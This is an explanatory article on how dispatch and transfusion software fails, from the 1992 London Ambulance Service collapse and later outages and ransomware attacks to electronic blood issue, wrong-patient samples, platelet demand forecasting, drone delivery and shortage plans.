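Suppose a crew leaves a patient at hospital and presses the button to say they are free, but the message does not get through. The computer still counts the ambulance as busy. When a call comes from the next street, it proposes a vehicle several miles away, which is then unavailable to other patients for longer. The computer also produces an "exception message", which somebody has to deal with. It may put the finished job back on the list of calls needing attention, so a second ambulance goes to a patient who has already left.

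A radio operator could have cleared up one such error by talking to the crew. But as the morning got busier, errors arrived faster than the separated staff could correct them, and messages scrolled off the top of their screens before anyone dealt with them. The growing lists slowed the computer down, and so did the shortage of free ambulances, because the software needed more processing to compare vehicles that were further away.

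Patients who had waited too long rang again, and their calls kept new callers waiting. The computer did not recognise all the duplicates. Crews who had driven across London for nothing became frustrated, and the inquiry team thought their frustration may have made them more likely to press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle. Either would have given the computer more false data and continued the cycle.

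Unanswered exception messages also generated more exception messages. The inquiry report gives no rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose staff can clear 60 messages an hour and 70 new ones arrive. The backlog would normally reach 80 after eight hours. But if every two unanswered messages also produced one more each hour, it would reach about 34 after two hours and more than 1,000 after eight. Even if new messages fell to 50 an hour after the first two hours, the backlog would keep growing, because the 34 old messages would be adding 17 an hour. Waiting for a quieter period would not be enough, so staff would have to stop old messages from generating new ones or bring in extra help.

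At one point somebody cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably increased the number of calls with no ambulance assigned. Callers' average wait for an answer peaked at about ten minutes.

Managers blamed unusually high demand. Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told the House of Commons two days later that calls had increased dramatically (Hansard, 1992). But the service had carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October. After adjusting for people ringing back, the inquiry team found that calls were only 6% above average. The failure had caused most of the apparent surge. The following February, Bottomley accepted that her explanation had not been strictly accurate (Hansard, 1993).

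The inquiry team concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" and did what its designers had intended. This is slightly generous, since the software was known to sometimes fail to choose the nearest ambulance. But the team believed that most of the wrong choices came from wrong data about the vehicles, and a flawless program would have made the same choices from that data. The designers had assumed almost perfect information, and the managers had then made it very hard for staff to correct errors.

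### Did anyone die because of it?

News reports suggested that the failure might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union said it had "directly led to patients dying". In the Commons, one MP described a woman who had a heart attack, waited 45 minutes for an ambulance and died after her husband drove her to hospital. Some other deaths that MPs raised were unrelated to the events of that week. In one case, from July, the ambulance crew set off in reasonable time but could not find the address.

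South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team pointed out that only a coroner could determine whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service in any of them. The team recommended that every news outlet that had reported such deaths make this clear.

The coroners' record doesn't prove that nobody died because of the delays. The 26 cases covered more than a year, so perhaps few of them concerned those two days. A coroner also may not be able to tell whether a very sick patient would have lived if help had come sooner.

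London received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. If cardiac arrests were as common among them as in the later Copenhagen trial, there would have been about 19 in two days. Fewer than one in ten of those patients would probably have survived even with a prompt ambulance, so as a rough estimate, delays might have killed one or two of them. Delays in treating severe asthma, bleeding and heart attacks could add to that number. Twenty deaths therefore seems too high an estimate, though it would have been lucky if the delays killed no one.

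### The crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to printing calls and letting people choose the ambulances. This worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November the system slowed and then locked up. Staff restarted their workstations, as the supplier had taught them, but that didn't help.

About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out an ambulance, and never freed that memory. At around 1,450 emergency calls a day, the code would have run roughly 30,000 times. If each run used a kilobyte, the server would have lost about 30 megabytes, which was a lot of memory in 1992. An afternoon's test would probably have missed the error, and the inquiry team doubted that conventional testing would have caught it.

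A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had designed the switchover for the paperless system, which the service had just stopped using. Managers had added printers in January as a temporary measure, so nobody had tested what would happen if the server failed while the control room was relying on them.

The control room switched to paper, radio and telephone. Staff listened to recordings of the night's calls to make sure they had not lost any. There was little disruption because few people were calling at that hour and the staff had been working from printed forms all week.

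### How London got a working system

The inquiry team still recommended computer-aided dispatch, but in stages, and thought a full system could take up to four years. The first stage would only record calls, find addresses and print the details. The second would give human allocators reliable information about where the ambulances were. In the third, the computer would at first only suggest which vehicles to send. Call takers would get authority to send them only once everyone trusted the suggestions.

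By February 1993 the service was answering emergency calls in six seconds on average, according to Hansard. Most of that improvement probably came from hiring more call takers, which would also have been sensible before October.

The service introduced a new call-taking system in 1996 and then added to it in stages. BTW Media, a technology news site, reports that research attributes the recovery to user involvement, prototypes, thorough testing and a simple, phased introduction. Progress was slow, however. *Disaster in London* (Dalcher, 1999) noted that the service had spent most of fourteen years trying to computerise dispatch and was "still trying".

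By 2009 the computer was automatically alerting the nearest ambulance, which was much of what the managers had wanted in 1992. E-Health Insider's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) reports that the system failed for nearly two hours on a busy Saturday night that March. Staff located ambulances on maps and spoke to the crews by radio. As in 1992, newspapers published a figure before the facts were established. They claimed that as many as 25 patients had waited up to an hour, which the service denied.

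### New Year's Day 2017

London's outage on New Year's Day 2017 resembled the crash of 4 November 1992. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces it to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped a database feature called the Recycle Bin from emptying properly. Under heavy use on New Year's Eve, the process that managed the Recycle Bin took up all the available computing power, and the system became unusable at about 12.30 a.m.

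Call handlers switched to paper forms and a card index with the same triage questions as the software. The service normally receives 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500, or about seven a minute. The paper system could not keep up. Neighbouring ambulance services were too busy to give more than limited help, so the London service had its calls redirected automatically to other emergency services. Those services answered and triaged 494 calls, and the London service sent the ambulances.

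Technicians had the computer running again within 90 minutes. Staff then had to enter the paper records while new calls kept arriving, so returning fully to normal took another four hours. The control room relied on paper for around six hours in all.

One patient died after a possible delay. The patient was conscious and breathing at the time of the call, so it was classed as Red 2, then the second-highest priority. No ambulance was free, so the call handler stayed on the line. When the patient suddenly got worse, the handler raised the priority, and an ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, but the patient had died. The service said that the number of calls and the paper system might both have delayed treatment, and it left the effect of the delay to a coroner. The two causes would be hard to separate, because some urgent patients wait on any New Year's night. The reviews found no other significant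 effect on patients.

The service had had outages before. An NHS England review counted ten unplanned ones between December 2013 and November 2016, eight of which had no reported effect. Consultants who reviewed the service's computing found that it had fewer outages than comparable organisations, which suggests that such failures are fairly common and usually pass without the public noticing. But they criticised the service for not carrying out regular maintenance.

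Working on paper went much better a few months later. On 26 April the service switched to paper overnight to install updates. The installation failed, and staff continued on paper until 1.30 p.m., through an ordinary working morning. The service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. By then staff had practised and were expecting the change, but the smaller number of calls probably mattered most.

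### When nobody notices that a message is lost

Dispatchers are less likely to notice a software failure if their screens don't freeze. During an outage in Baltimore on 24 June 2025, dispatchers told police that they had requested an ambulance, but the request never reached the fire department. Officers had restrained Dontae Melton Jr., a 31-year-old man in an apparent mental health crisis. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026), the officers first asked for an ambulance at 9.48 p.m. and asked four more times as his condition worsened. One officer suggested going to the nearest fire station to find out what was happening, but the sergeant refused.

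After almost 40 minutes the officers drove Melton to a hospital, where he died. The medical examiner attributed his death to a combination of drugs, overheating and restraint, and classified it as a homicide. The outage therefore can't be treated as the only cause, and nobody knows whether an ambulance would have saved him. Local critics, including Baltimore Beat, have noted how much officials blamed the computer.

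The extent of the outage was also unclear at first. EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff, reported that 30 minutes of radio recordings from that night were missing. City officials later said that the dispatch system was 20 years old, had broken down several times in 2025 and would probably take several years to replace. Heat may have caused the June failure, according to CBS News' *A mom says failures in Baltimore's 911 system led to her son's*.

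A similar fault occurred during a fatal fire in Auckland. The fire service's message to the ambulance service failed to go through, and staff noticed the error late, then telephoned instead. NZ Herald's *Revealed* reports that the link between the two systems had 39 problems in one year, up from six in 2021. After the fire, the fire service made the error message green so that dispatchers would see it.

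Having the receiving system confirm every request would be more reliable. If no confirmation came within, say, 30 seconds, an alarm would prompt the dispatcher to telephone. This could have exposed the fault in Baltimore before 9.49 p.m., if the alarm did not depend on the part that had failed.

### Attacks on dispatch and triage systems

In August 2022 attackers hit Advanced, an NHS software supplier, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. Its Adastra software, used by about 85% of NHS 111 services, passed patients' details from the 111 telephone line to ambulance services and out-of-hours doctors. The 111 services kept answering calls, but many call handlers had to write details on paper and pass them on by telephone. Some services waited weeks to get the software back.

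In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Advanced £3.07 million. It found that the attackers had got in through a customer account that didn't require a second proof of identity. The ambulance services had no control over that account, yet its weak protection affected patients across the country. Two years after the attack on Advanced, an attack on the laboratory company Synnovis similarly disrupted blood testing in London.

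Smaller places have had attacks too. In August 2026, malware disrupted emergency call routing and dispatch in Suisun City, California, and officials shut down the city's entire network to contain it. Dispatchers moved to the county's dispatch centre and kept taking calls, according to CBS News' *Northern California city declares emergency after malware disrupts 911, public safety systems*. In Vermont, emergency responders used pen and paper during an outage that officials linked to a security threat (Solsaa, 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*).

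### Which fallback works?

A spare computer doesn't help with a design fault like the one in London's dispatch software in October 1992, because it would assign ambulances just as badly from the same bad data. The service recovered by having people choose the ambulances again and talk to crews by radio, while keeping the parts of the software that worked, such as call entry and the address finder. Deciding to switch was harder. The software gave no alert that it had failed, and managers took from Monday morning until Tuesday afternoon to give up on it.

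A crash is easier to recognise, and a tested spare server is probably the best protection. On 4 November 1992 a second server would have started with empty memory and could have run for weeks before the same error stopped it. Working on paper was enough that night and in April 2017, but at New Year other emergency services also had to take calls. Paper also cannot replace a telephone line. In October 2026 Oakland, California, lost its dispatch software, internet and telephones together, and the county began answering its emergency calls about 75 minutes later, according to CBS News' *Oakland 911 system goes down, calls rerouted to Alameda County*.

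After a cyberattack, restarting the computer may spread the damage or destroy evidence, and a spare on the same network may also be infected. Suisun City's dispatchers could keep working because the county had a separate centre. A neighbour can help in this way only if it has spare staff and different software. When attackers hit Advanced, so many NHS 111 services used the same product that most of their neighbours had lost it too, and staff had to use paper and the telephone.

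## How does a computer decide which blood a patient may receive?

Matching blood is a much simpler problem for a computer than choosing an ambulance, because the computer only has to check whether one unit suits one patient. It doesn't have to rank patients or predict where the next call will come from. For red cells, most of the answer fits into a small table. Most of the danger comes from outside the computer, when somebody takes a sample from the wrong person or carries a unit to the wrong bed.

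### Why the wrong group can kill

Red cells have molecules called antigens on their surface. In the ABO system, group A cells carry the A antigen, group B cells carry B, group AB cells carry both and group O cells carry neither. From early childhood, people have antibodies in their plasma, the liquid part of the blood, against whichever of the two antigens they lack. A group O patient therefore has antibodies against both A and B, even if they have never had a transfusion.

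If a nurse gives group A cells to that patient, the antibodies attach to the cells and set off an immune reaction that bursts them. The contents of the burst cells can damage the kidneys, and the reaction can cause shock and uncontrolled bleeding. Some patients die, while others have no symptoms.

| Patient's group | Compatible red cells | Compatible plasma |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | O, A, B, AB |
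| A | A, O | A, AB |
| B | B, O | B, AB |
| AB | AB, A, B, O | AB |

The rule for plasma is the reverse because plasma contains the donor's antibodies. Group O red cells are ABO-compatible with every patient, but only group O patients can safely receive group O plasma.

Red cells also carry many other antigens. The best known is D, which is present in "A positive" blood and absent from "A negative" blood. People don't normally have antibodies against these antigens until a transfusion or pregnancy exposes them to somebody else's cells. The antibodies can then destroy the cells in a later transfusion or harm a baby in a later pregnancy.

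Swarbrick, Tuckley and Wroe (2026) give an example in *Incorrect Blood Component Transfused (IBCT)*, part of the annual report of Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), the UK's scheme for reporting transfusion errors and reactions. After a caesarean, a woman received red cells carrying an antigen called K. The transfusion did her no immediate harm, but she developed an antibody to K, which doctors found during her next pregnancy, and she decided not to have any more children.

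### The rule for electronic issue

Electronic issue replaces a laboratory test called the crossmatch. The FDA's *Computer Crossmatch* (2011), guidance from the American regulator of medicines and blood products, describes the checks that the computer makes instead:

1. The patient needs two matching results for ABO group and D type. The second can come from an earlier sample or from a new one.
2. The patient's antibody screen must be negative. For this test, the laboratory mixes the patient's plasma with test cells that carry a known range of antigens.
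3. The records must show no earlier antibody that could cause a transfusion reaction. Antibodies can fade until a screen misses them, then return after a transfusion.
4. The sample must be recent enough. If the patient has been pregnant or had a transfusion in the past three months, the sample expires at midnight on the third day after collection, so a Monday sample lasts until Thursday night.
5. The unit must have a compatible group. The computer also needs to know about any antibodies in the donor's blood and any special requirements, such as cells that the blood service has irradiated.

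If the patient has a troublesome antibody or conflicting group results, the laboratory has to go back to mixing samples. If the unit doesn't fit the rules, the computer displays a warning.

The FDA lets each laboratory choose how strong each warning should be. The software might let the user continue, require a code, require a supervisor's code, or block the unit under all circumstances. An absolute block is the obvious choice for red cells of an incompatible ABO group. A stronger warning also gives the computer more authority. It only advises if anyone can dismiss the message, but an absolute block lets it refuse the unit on its own.

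British rules use much the same criteria. The British Society for Haematology's *Possible scenarios for defining a historical sample suitable for use* allows electronic issue if the ABO and D results agree and the patient has no previous significant antibodies. An older group result from a linked hospital can count, unless someone transferred it by hand. According to *Pre-Transfusion Compatibility Procedures (bsh 2012)*, a set of notes on the Society's main guideline, the laboratory's computer, not staff, must determine whether a patient is eligible. American guidance is looser here and accepts some manual checks, such as staff looking up old antibody records.

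Skipping the crossmatch removes some protection. The FDA acknowledges that no single screening method reliably detects every dangerous antibody. A patient might have an antibody to a rare antigen that is on the donor's cells but not on the test cells, and mixing the patient's and donor's samples could reveal it. Regulators have accepted this small risk in return for speed and fewer clerical mistakes.

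The FDA approved the first American computer crossmatch in March 1994. By September 2001 it had approved 33 of more than 5,000 US blood establishments to use the method, and knew of no serious injury or death from it. This record is reassuring, but these early users had to apply for permission and were probably more careful than average. The record also depends on hospitals recognising and reporting any harm.

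### Taking blood from a locked refrigerator

Once a computer can clear a unit of blood, the blood can be stored in a different building from the laboratory. With remote release, a hospital keeps a locked refrigerator near its operating theatres or at a smaller hospital with no laboratory. A nurse scans a barcode that identifies the patient. If the refrigerator unlocks, the nurse scans a unit and attaches a label with the patient's details. The software does not issue incompatible units.

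The idea of remote release is nearly as old as electronic issue. The FDA's references include a 1998 paper by Cheng on "self service" electronic blood banking, and *Guidelines for transfusion and immunohaematology laboratory practice* (2020), used in Australia and New Zealand, has a section on remote release. In Oxford, Staves, Murphy and colleagues tried the method in cardiac surgery. They reported in 2008 that the median time to get urgent red cells fell from 24 minutes to about one minute. Much of that gain came from having the blood close by. The comparison didn't test whether remote release prevents wrong transfusions, which are so rare that one surgical unit could go many years without one.

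The refrigerator's software also can't check which patient the nurse takes the blood to, so some hospitals have staff scan the patient's wristband and the unit again at the bedside. Swarbrick and colleagues counted 29 UK transfusions in 2025 in which a collection error led clinical staff to give the wrong component. Staff had used a computer system to collect the blood in 13 of these and paper in nine. These numbers can't show which method is safer, because nobody has counted how many collections went well with each.

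### Samples from the wrong patient

A laboratory can only test the blood in the tube. Suppose a doctor takes blood from a group A patient but labels it with the name of a group O patient in the next bed. The analyser will correctly find group A, and the computer will store the result under the wrong name. If the computer has an earlier result for the group O patient, it can detect the conflict. Without one, it could approve group A cells that might kill the group O patient.

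This is why the rule requires two blood group results. If 1 sample in 2,000 comes from the wrong patient and the mistakes are independent, both samples will be wrong about once in 4 million pairs (2,000 × 2,000). The 1-in-2,000 rate is illustrative, but an international survey of hospitals in the early 2000s found a similar one.

But the two samples may not be independent. A busy nurse might fill both tubes at the same bedside and put one aside to send later. If that patient is the wrong one, the two results will still match, and the computer will treat the match as confirmation. If one pair in ten were collected this way, the chance that both samples are wrong would be about 1 in 20,000 (1/2,000 × 1/10), 200 times as high as if the samples were independent.

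Testing the same tube twice can catch a laboratory mistake but, again, not one made at the bedside, so the FDA recommends a separately drawn sample where possible. Obaidallah, Downie and colleagues (2022) describe a more practical safeguard in *Implementation of a blood bank generated tube for second blood group determination*. The laboratory supplies a special tube for the second sample, so ward staff can't fill it at the same time as the first.

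In 2025, UK hospitals reported 992 blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's details that they caught before any harm was done, the most SHOT has received in a year. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) attributes 394 of them mainly to staff not identifying the patient properly and 335 to staff labelling the tube away from the patient. Hospitals detected about four in five during laboratory testing or when staff reviewed the results. SHOT doesn't publish the number of samples hospitals take, so its count can't be used to calculate an error rate. The count also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

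In one case a midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another woman with the same first name, surname and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the full date of birth was different, assumed it was a clerical error and changed the record. The laboratory discovered the mix-up because the new sample's blood group didn't match the old one. If the two women had had the same blood group, this check would not have caught the mistake.

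Rosa and colleagues knew both blood groups for 719 of the 992 errors. In 336 of these (47%), the intended patient could have received incompatible red cells. The share among all wrong-patient samples is probably lower, because laboratories are more likely to notice a swap when the groups differ. If 48% of patients are group O, 38% A, 10% B and 4% AB, a random swap could lead to a transfusion of incompatible red cells about 34% of the time.

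International evidence suggests that checking a sample against old records catches more errors than taking a second sample. *Wrong blood in tube error* (Dunbar and Kaufman, 2021) covers 331 samples, from 36 centres in 11 countries, in which the blood did not come from the patient named on the label. Testing before transfusion caught 191 of them, but only 38 of those were found through a second sample. A second sample matters most for a patient new to the hospital, because the computer has no old result to compare with the first.

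### How often patients receive the wrong blood

Five UK patients received ABO-incompatible red cells in 2025, and three received incompatible plasma, according to *Headline Data* (Narayan, Hughes and Poles, 2026). All eight recovered, though three of those given red cells needed intensive or high-dependency care. *Participation in United Kingdom (UK) Haemovigilance* (Poles, 2026) reports that blood services issued 1,569,445 units of red cells that year, so the rate was about one case per 314,000 units issued. For plasma, it was about one in 87,000.

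Only one patient received incompatible red cells in 2024, but the rise to five may be chance, because the yearly count has varied between none and seven since 2015. Over those 11 years there were 44 cases and three deaths. Narayan and colleagues attribute 41 of the 44 cases to clinical staff, including 17 to errors in collecting the blood and 20 to errors in giving it. Only about four seem to have begun with a sample from the wrong patient, although such samples are by far the most common near miss. The checks on blood groups therefore appear to work very well.

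Narayan and colleagues count 37 incompatible red cell transfusions in the ten years to 2025 and 2,949 near misses that could have caused one, or about 80 near misses for each incompatible transfusion. In most of the near misses, the blood sample was not from the patient named on the label. Staff detected many of these errors only because an earlier blood group was on record.

A better matching rule would not have prevented the mix-up in one of the 2025 cases. Two patients on a ward, one group A and the other group B, needed red cells at about the same time. The laboratory prepared a suitable unit for each, but a porter brought both units together, against the policy of collecting one at a time. The nurses checked the units at their station instead of at the bedside, then gave each patient the other's blood. They had scanners that could have compared the units with the patients' wristbands,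 but they didn't use them. One patient went to intensive care and needed treatment to filter the blood.

Other countries have similar rates with different precautions. Narayan and colleagues cite published rates of 0.19 incompatible transfusions per 100,000 units in France, 0.28 in the UK and 0.71 in Germany. France and Germany use similar checks at the patient's side, yet Germany's rate is almost four times France's. Some of that gap may come from differences in how thoroughly hospitals report errors.

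Incompatible blood is also no longer one of the main causes of transfusion deaths in the UK. SHOT linked 54 deaths to transfusion in 2025, or about one for every 40,000 blood components issued. Of these, 24 were linked to fluid overloading the circulation and 15 to delays, though in many cases the link was only a possibility. The one death that transfusion definitely caused followed a reaction in a patient whose red cells were difficult to match. A computer that wrongly refuses blood to a bleeding patient may therefore be as dangerous as one that clears the wrong unit.

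### Errors involving software

*Errors Related to Information Technology (IT)* (Rowley, Rahimi and Davies, 2026) counts 889 reports involving software or other IT in 2025, up from 763 the year before. These errors caused no deaths but may have contributed to 15 cases of serious harm. UK blood services issued about 2.16 million components in 2025.

The total of 889 overstates how often software contributed to errors. In 245 of the cases, hospitals reported that IT could have prevented the error, but they often didn't have the right system. In the other 644, existing systems, or the way people used them, contributed to the error. The rise from 763 doesn't prove that the systems are getting more dangerous, because more hospitals are using such software and reporting problems with it.

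In 55 cases staff didn't heed a warning in the software. In another 33, somebody had failed to update the warning properly or had disabled it by mistake. SHOT's *Errors Related to Information Technology (IT)* (2025) found software problems in all four ABO-incompatible transfusions of 2024. Staff had overridden the laboratory computer's alerts, or the computer lacked a necessary function.

Bone marrow transplants complicate the rules because a patient's blood group can gradually change to the donor's, so the patient may need different groups for red cells and platelets (cell fragments that help blood clot). Swarbrick and colleagues describe a laboratory scientist who acknowledged two computer warnings about a transplant patient's platelets and then issued a unit that one of the warnings had ruled out. A nurse caught the mistake in a check before the transfusion. The hospital blamed alert fatigue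 and software that couldn't handle transplant patients properly.

Errors also occur in electronic issue itself. Swarbrick and colleagues record 20 laboratory testing errors in 2025 in which patients received red cells by electronic issue when it wasn't appropriate for them. None of these patients was among the year's ABO-incompatible red cell cases, all of which came from clinical errors. SHOT doesn't report how many units hospitals release electronically, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 20 errors.

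In another case the computer blocked blood that it should have released. A patient began bleeding heavily during emergency bowel surgery, soon after the hospital installed new laboratory software. Each time staff tried to issue red cells electronically, they got an error message. The laboratory had two samples from the patient, and the newer one had automatically invalidated the older one. Staff kept scanning the older sample's barcode, and the message didn't clearly direct them to the newer one. Nobody had tested this situation before the software went live, and this was the first major haemorrhage since the change.

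### The attack on Synnovis

Hospitals in south-east London, including Guy's, St Thomas' and King's College, lost much of their ability to match blood on 3 June 2024, when ransomware hit Synnovis, the company that ran their laboratories. A criminal group called Qilin carried out the attack, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reports that the hospitals cancelled more than a thousand operations.

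Sky News reports that the hospitals couldn't match blood and had to use group O for everyone. Group O red cells were the safest choice because they carry neither the A nor the B antigen. They can still harm a patient who has an antibody against another antigen, such as K, and doctors without access to the old records may not know about the antibody.

This fallback uses up group O quickly. Suppose 100 patients each need one unit and 48 of them are group O. The hospital needs 48 units of group O if it can give every patient their own group, but 100 if it can't match anyone. The pressure is even greater on group O negative, because only a small minority of donors can give it and hospitals prefer it for girls and younger women of unknown blood group, to avoid exposing them to the D antigen.

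The extra demand contributed to a national shortage of group O, according to Sky News. NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies hospitals in England, appealed for group O donors a week after the attack. In late July it issued an amber alert asking hospitals, including those outside the affected part of London, to save group O for essential cases.

Temporary procedures carry their own risks. SHOT's report on 2025 describes a heart bypass operation at an unnamed hospital during a cyberattack. The hospital had told surgical teams to get a blood specialist's approval before the laboratory would prepare any red cells. This team hadn't done so, even though the patient was borderline anaemic and likely to need blood. When they called the laboratory during the operation, they learned that no blood had been approved and had to wait while staff contacted the specialist on call. Rowley and colleagues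 link 41 errors that year to planned or unplanned computer downtime.

A year after the Synnovis attack, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" (BBC News, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*). Claims Journal (2025) calls it the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The trust didn't identify the test, so the delay may not have involved matching blood.

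## Does software decide who gets scarce blood?

Software rarely decides which of two patients gets the last units of blood. People who claim that computers set transfusion priority usually treat four decisions as one: how much blood to stock, where to send it, which patient is bleeding dangerously, and who goes without in a shortage. Software has the most influence over how much blood to stock and the least over who goes without.

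### How much to stock

Platelets are the hardest blood component to stock because they last only five to seven days, and testing uses about two of those days. A hospital that orders too few may keep a bleeding patient waiting, and one that orders too many throws some away.

The best-known attempt to automate the forecast came from Stanford University's hospital and blood centre, where staff had estimated each day's needs by hand. Guan, Tian and colleagues built a statistical model from 29 months of hospital records (*Big data modeling to predict platelet usage and minimize wastage*, 2017). *Predicting platelet usage* (Tibshirani, 2018), a set of slides by a team member, explains that the team first tried to predict each patient's needs, but 30% of patients had no blood count on record and the hospital's files often didn't match. The team therefore used hospital-wide totals, such as the number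 of patients on each ward, the number with low blood counts and the operations scheduled for the next three days, along with the day of the week.

The model predicts how many units the hospital will need over the next three days, then subtracts what it already has or expects:

order = predicted need − units in stock − units due in the next two days

Suppose the prediction is 120 units, 35 usable units are in stock and 55 are on their way. The order is 120 − 35 − 55 = 30 units, to arrive in three days.

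The team's first model predicted platelet use as accurately as it could, and the researchers added a safety margin by trial and error. But a blood bank needs more than an accurate forecast, because running ten units short is worse than discarding ten. The second version calculated the ordering formula that would have wasted the fewest units in the past while always leaving a reserve. People chose the size of that reserve, and so decided how much waste to accept for a lower risk of shortage.

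On past data, the model cut the share of platelets that expired from 10.5% to 3.2% and left more than ten units in stock at the end of every day. Tibshirani's slides report a fall from 8% to 2%, perhaps because they cover a shorter period. The blood centre started using the model in July 2018, but no results from live use appear to have followed. Posit's *Forecasting platelet blood bag demand to reduce inventory wastage*, the summary of a later talk on the project, describes a screen that shows staff the predictions alongside the model's past performance. The screen was meant to build the trust needed to adopt the model's orders, which suggests that people still had the final say.

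Later research mostly supports the Stanford result. *AI and Blood Banking* (Engelke, Çinar-Koraş and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 forecasting studies and found that models for whole hospitals roughly halved the share of platelets that expired, but that these models still need testing on data from other hospitals. For regional forecasts, complex neural networks had no consistent advantage over simpler statistical methods.

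Some forecasting software also chooses its own method. In *A robust autonomous method for blood demand forecasting*, Turkulainen, Wemelsfelder and colleagues describe a system that compares several methods on recent weeks of red cell demand and uses the one with the smallest error. It did best on partly artificial data in which the pattern of demand changed. On real data from Finland and the Netherlands, a plain average of all the methods did about as well, with typical errors of about 6% and 4%. A blood service may therefore gain little from a more elaborate forecast until its pattern of demand changes.

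Such tools can be slow to reach daily use, as they have been in England. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant was managing its platelet stocks with a spreadsheet, according to Cranfield University's *Cranfield investigates ways to improve platelet distribution*. NHS England then described an AI platform that forecast platelet supply and demand up to seven days ahead, using data such as weather and bank holidays. The platform beat earlier methods by more than 10% on past data. Its developer promised figures from live use for early 2020, but none seem to have appeared. techUK's *NHS Blood and Transplant* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the blood service was looking for a new planning system because its existing tools lacked flexibility.

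Software can also reduce waste by choosing which unit to issue. Hospitals normally issue the oldest platelets first, but wards return some of them unused, and an old unit may expire before anyone else needs it. In *Many happy returns*, Farrington, Alimam and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which requests would end in a return, so that the blood bank could send fresher units to those patients. Given one request that ended in a return and one that didn't, the model would rate the first as more likely to be returned 74% of the time. Every patient still gets platelets under this rule, and the software affects only how old they are.

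### Where to send it

Hospitals usually decide where blood goes by ordering it. In Canada they place their orders a day ahead, and the regional centres don't know the actual demand behind those orders, according to *Demand forecasting for platelet usage*. Without that information, a supplier can't easily distinguish a hospital that is nearly out from one topping up a comfortable reserve.

In Rwanda, the American company Zipline has delivered blood by drone since 2016. Hospital staff send an order to a distribution centre, where workers pack the blood into a small fixed-wing drone. The drone flies a planned route by itself, drops the package by parachute and returns to base. If two hospitals want the last unit of a rare blood group, the flight software does not decide which one gets it.

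In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 of these orders, from March 2017 to the end of 2019. About 43% were emergencies. The average delivery took just under 50 minutes, which was 79 minutes faster than the estimated time by road, or 98 minutes faster than the Google Maps estimate. The researchers did not time vans and drones on the same orders, so the saving is approximate, but only a very large error in the road estimates would remove it.

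Hospitals also threw away less blood. Once the deliveries began, about seven fewer units expired each month across the hospitals in the study, a fall of 67% after a year. Central storage probably explains much of this. If 20 hospitals each keep two units of a rare group, they hold 40 units, most of which may expire. A central store that can reach any of the 20 within an hour might manage with ten units.

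The study measured delivery time and waste, but not survival. Zipline has since publicised estimates that deaths from bleeding after childbirth fell by more than half at the hospitals it serves. A large benefit is plausible, because a woman with severe bleeding can die within a couple of hours. But each hospital has few such deaths, and maternity care in Rwanda was improving for other reasons, so the size of the effect on deaths is much less certain than the faster delivery.

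### Which patient is bleeding dangerously

Software advises on who needs blood most urgently, but it doesn't decide. The US Army developed an algorithm called APPRAISE-HRI to help medics find casualties who are bleeding heavily, including internally. It uses only heart rate and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The program discards readings that look unreliable, puts the rest into a regression formula fitted to data from past patients, and reports a low, average or high risk of haemorrhage. The FDA has since cleared it.

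Stallings and colleagues described the algorithm in the journal *Shock* in 2023. They used data from 1,659 trauma patients, 198 of whom (12%) had a haemorrhage. A high-risk result multiplied the odds of haemorrhage by 5.75, which raised the probability from 12% to about 44%. A low-risk result multiplied the odds by 0.28, which lowered the probability to just under 4%.

The index would be useful to a medic with ten casualties and two units of blood, but the medic would still have to decide who gets the blood. More than half the patients in the high-risk group would not have a haemorrhage as the study defined it, and about one in 27 in the low-risk group would. If three casualties are rated high risk, the index doesn't rank them. Young, fit people can also keep a nearly normal blood pressure until they have lost a lot of blood, so an early low-risk result is weak evidence that they are not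 bleeding badly.

The definition of haemorrhage is also a problem. The researchers counted patients who had bleeding injuries and received at least one unit of red cells within 24 hours. Doctors had decided who got those cells, so the algorithm partly learned to predict their decisions, much as an ambulance model trained on hospital transport learns the habits of ambulance crews. A patient who bled to death before a transfusion could begin would not be counted.

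Other models use more information. AABB's *How Artificial Intelligence is Transforming Transfusion Medicine*, an article from an American transfusion association, describes a multinational study whose models predicted who would need blood before reaching hospital. They used injury patterns, vital signs and drugs already given, and outperformed conventional methods. But the models for individual patients that Engelke and colleagues reviewed scored anywhere from 45%, slightly worse than chance, to 97% on the scale where Farrington's model scored 74%. Few of these tools have had a trial in everyday care, and none seems to have been shown to help patients live longer.

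### Who goes without in a shortage

Blood services hold only enough of most components to supply hospitals for a few days to a week, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *The future of data in transfusion medicine*. When stocks fall too far, doctors apply written plans that set out which patients should wait.

The plan for red cells in England has three phases, called green, amber and red. NHS Blood and Transplant declares the phase for the country, based mainly on how many days its stocks will last. The plan also puts patients into three categories.

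| Category | Typical patients | Amber phase | Red phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major bleeding, emergency surgery, life-threatening anaemia | Transfuse | Transfuse |
| 2 | Urgent but not emergency surgery; anaemia with symptoms that don't threaten life | Transfuse | Do not transfuse |
| 3 | Planned surgery with more than a 20% chance of needing two or more units | Postpone | Postpone |

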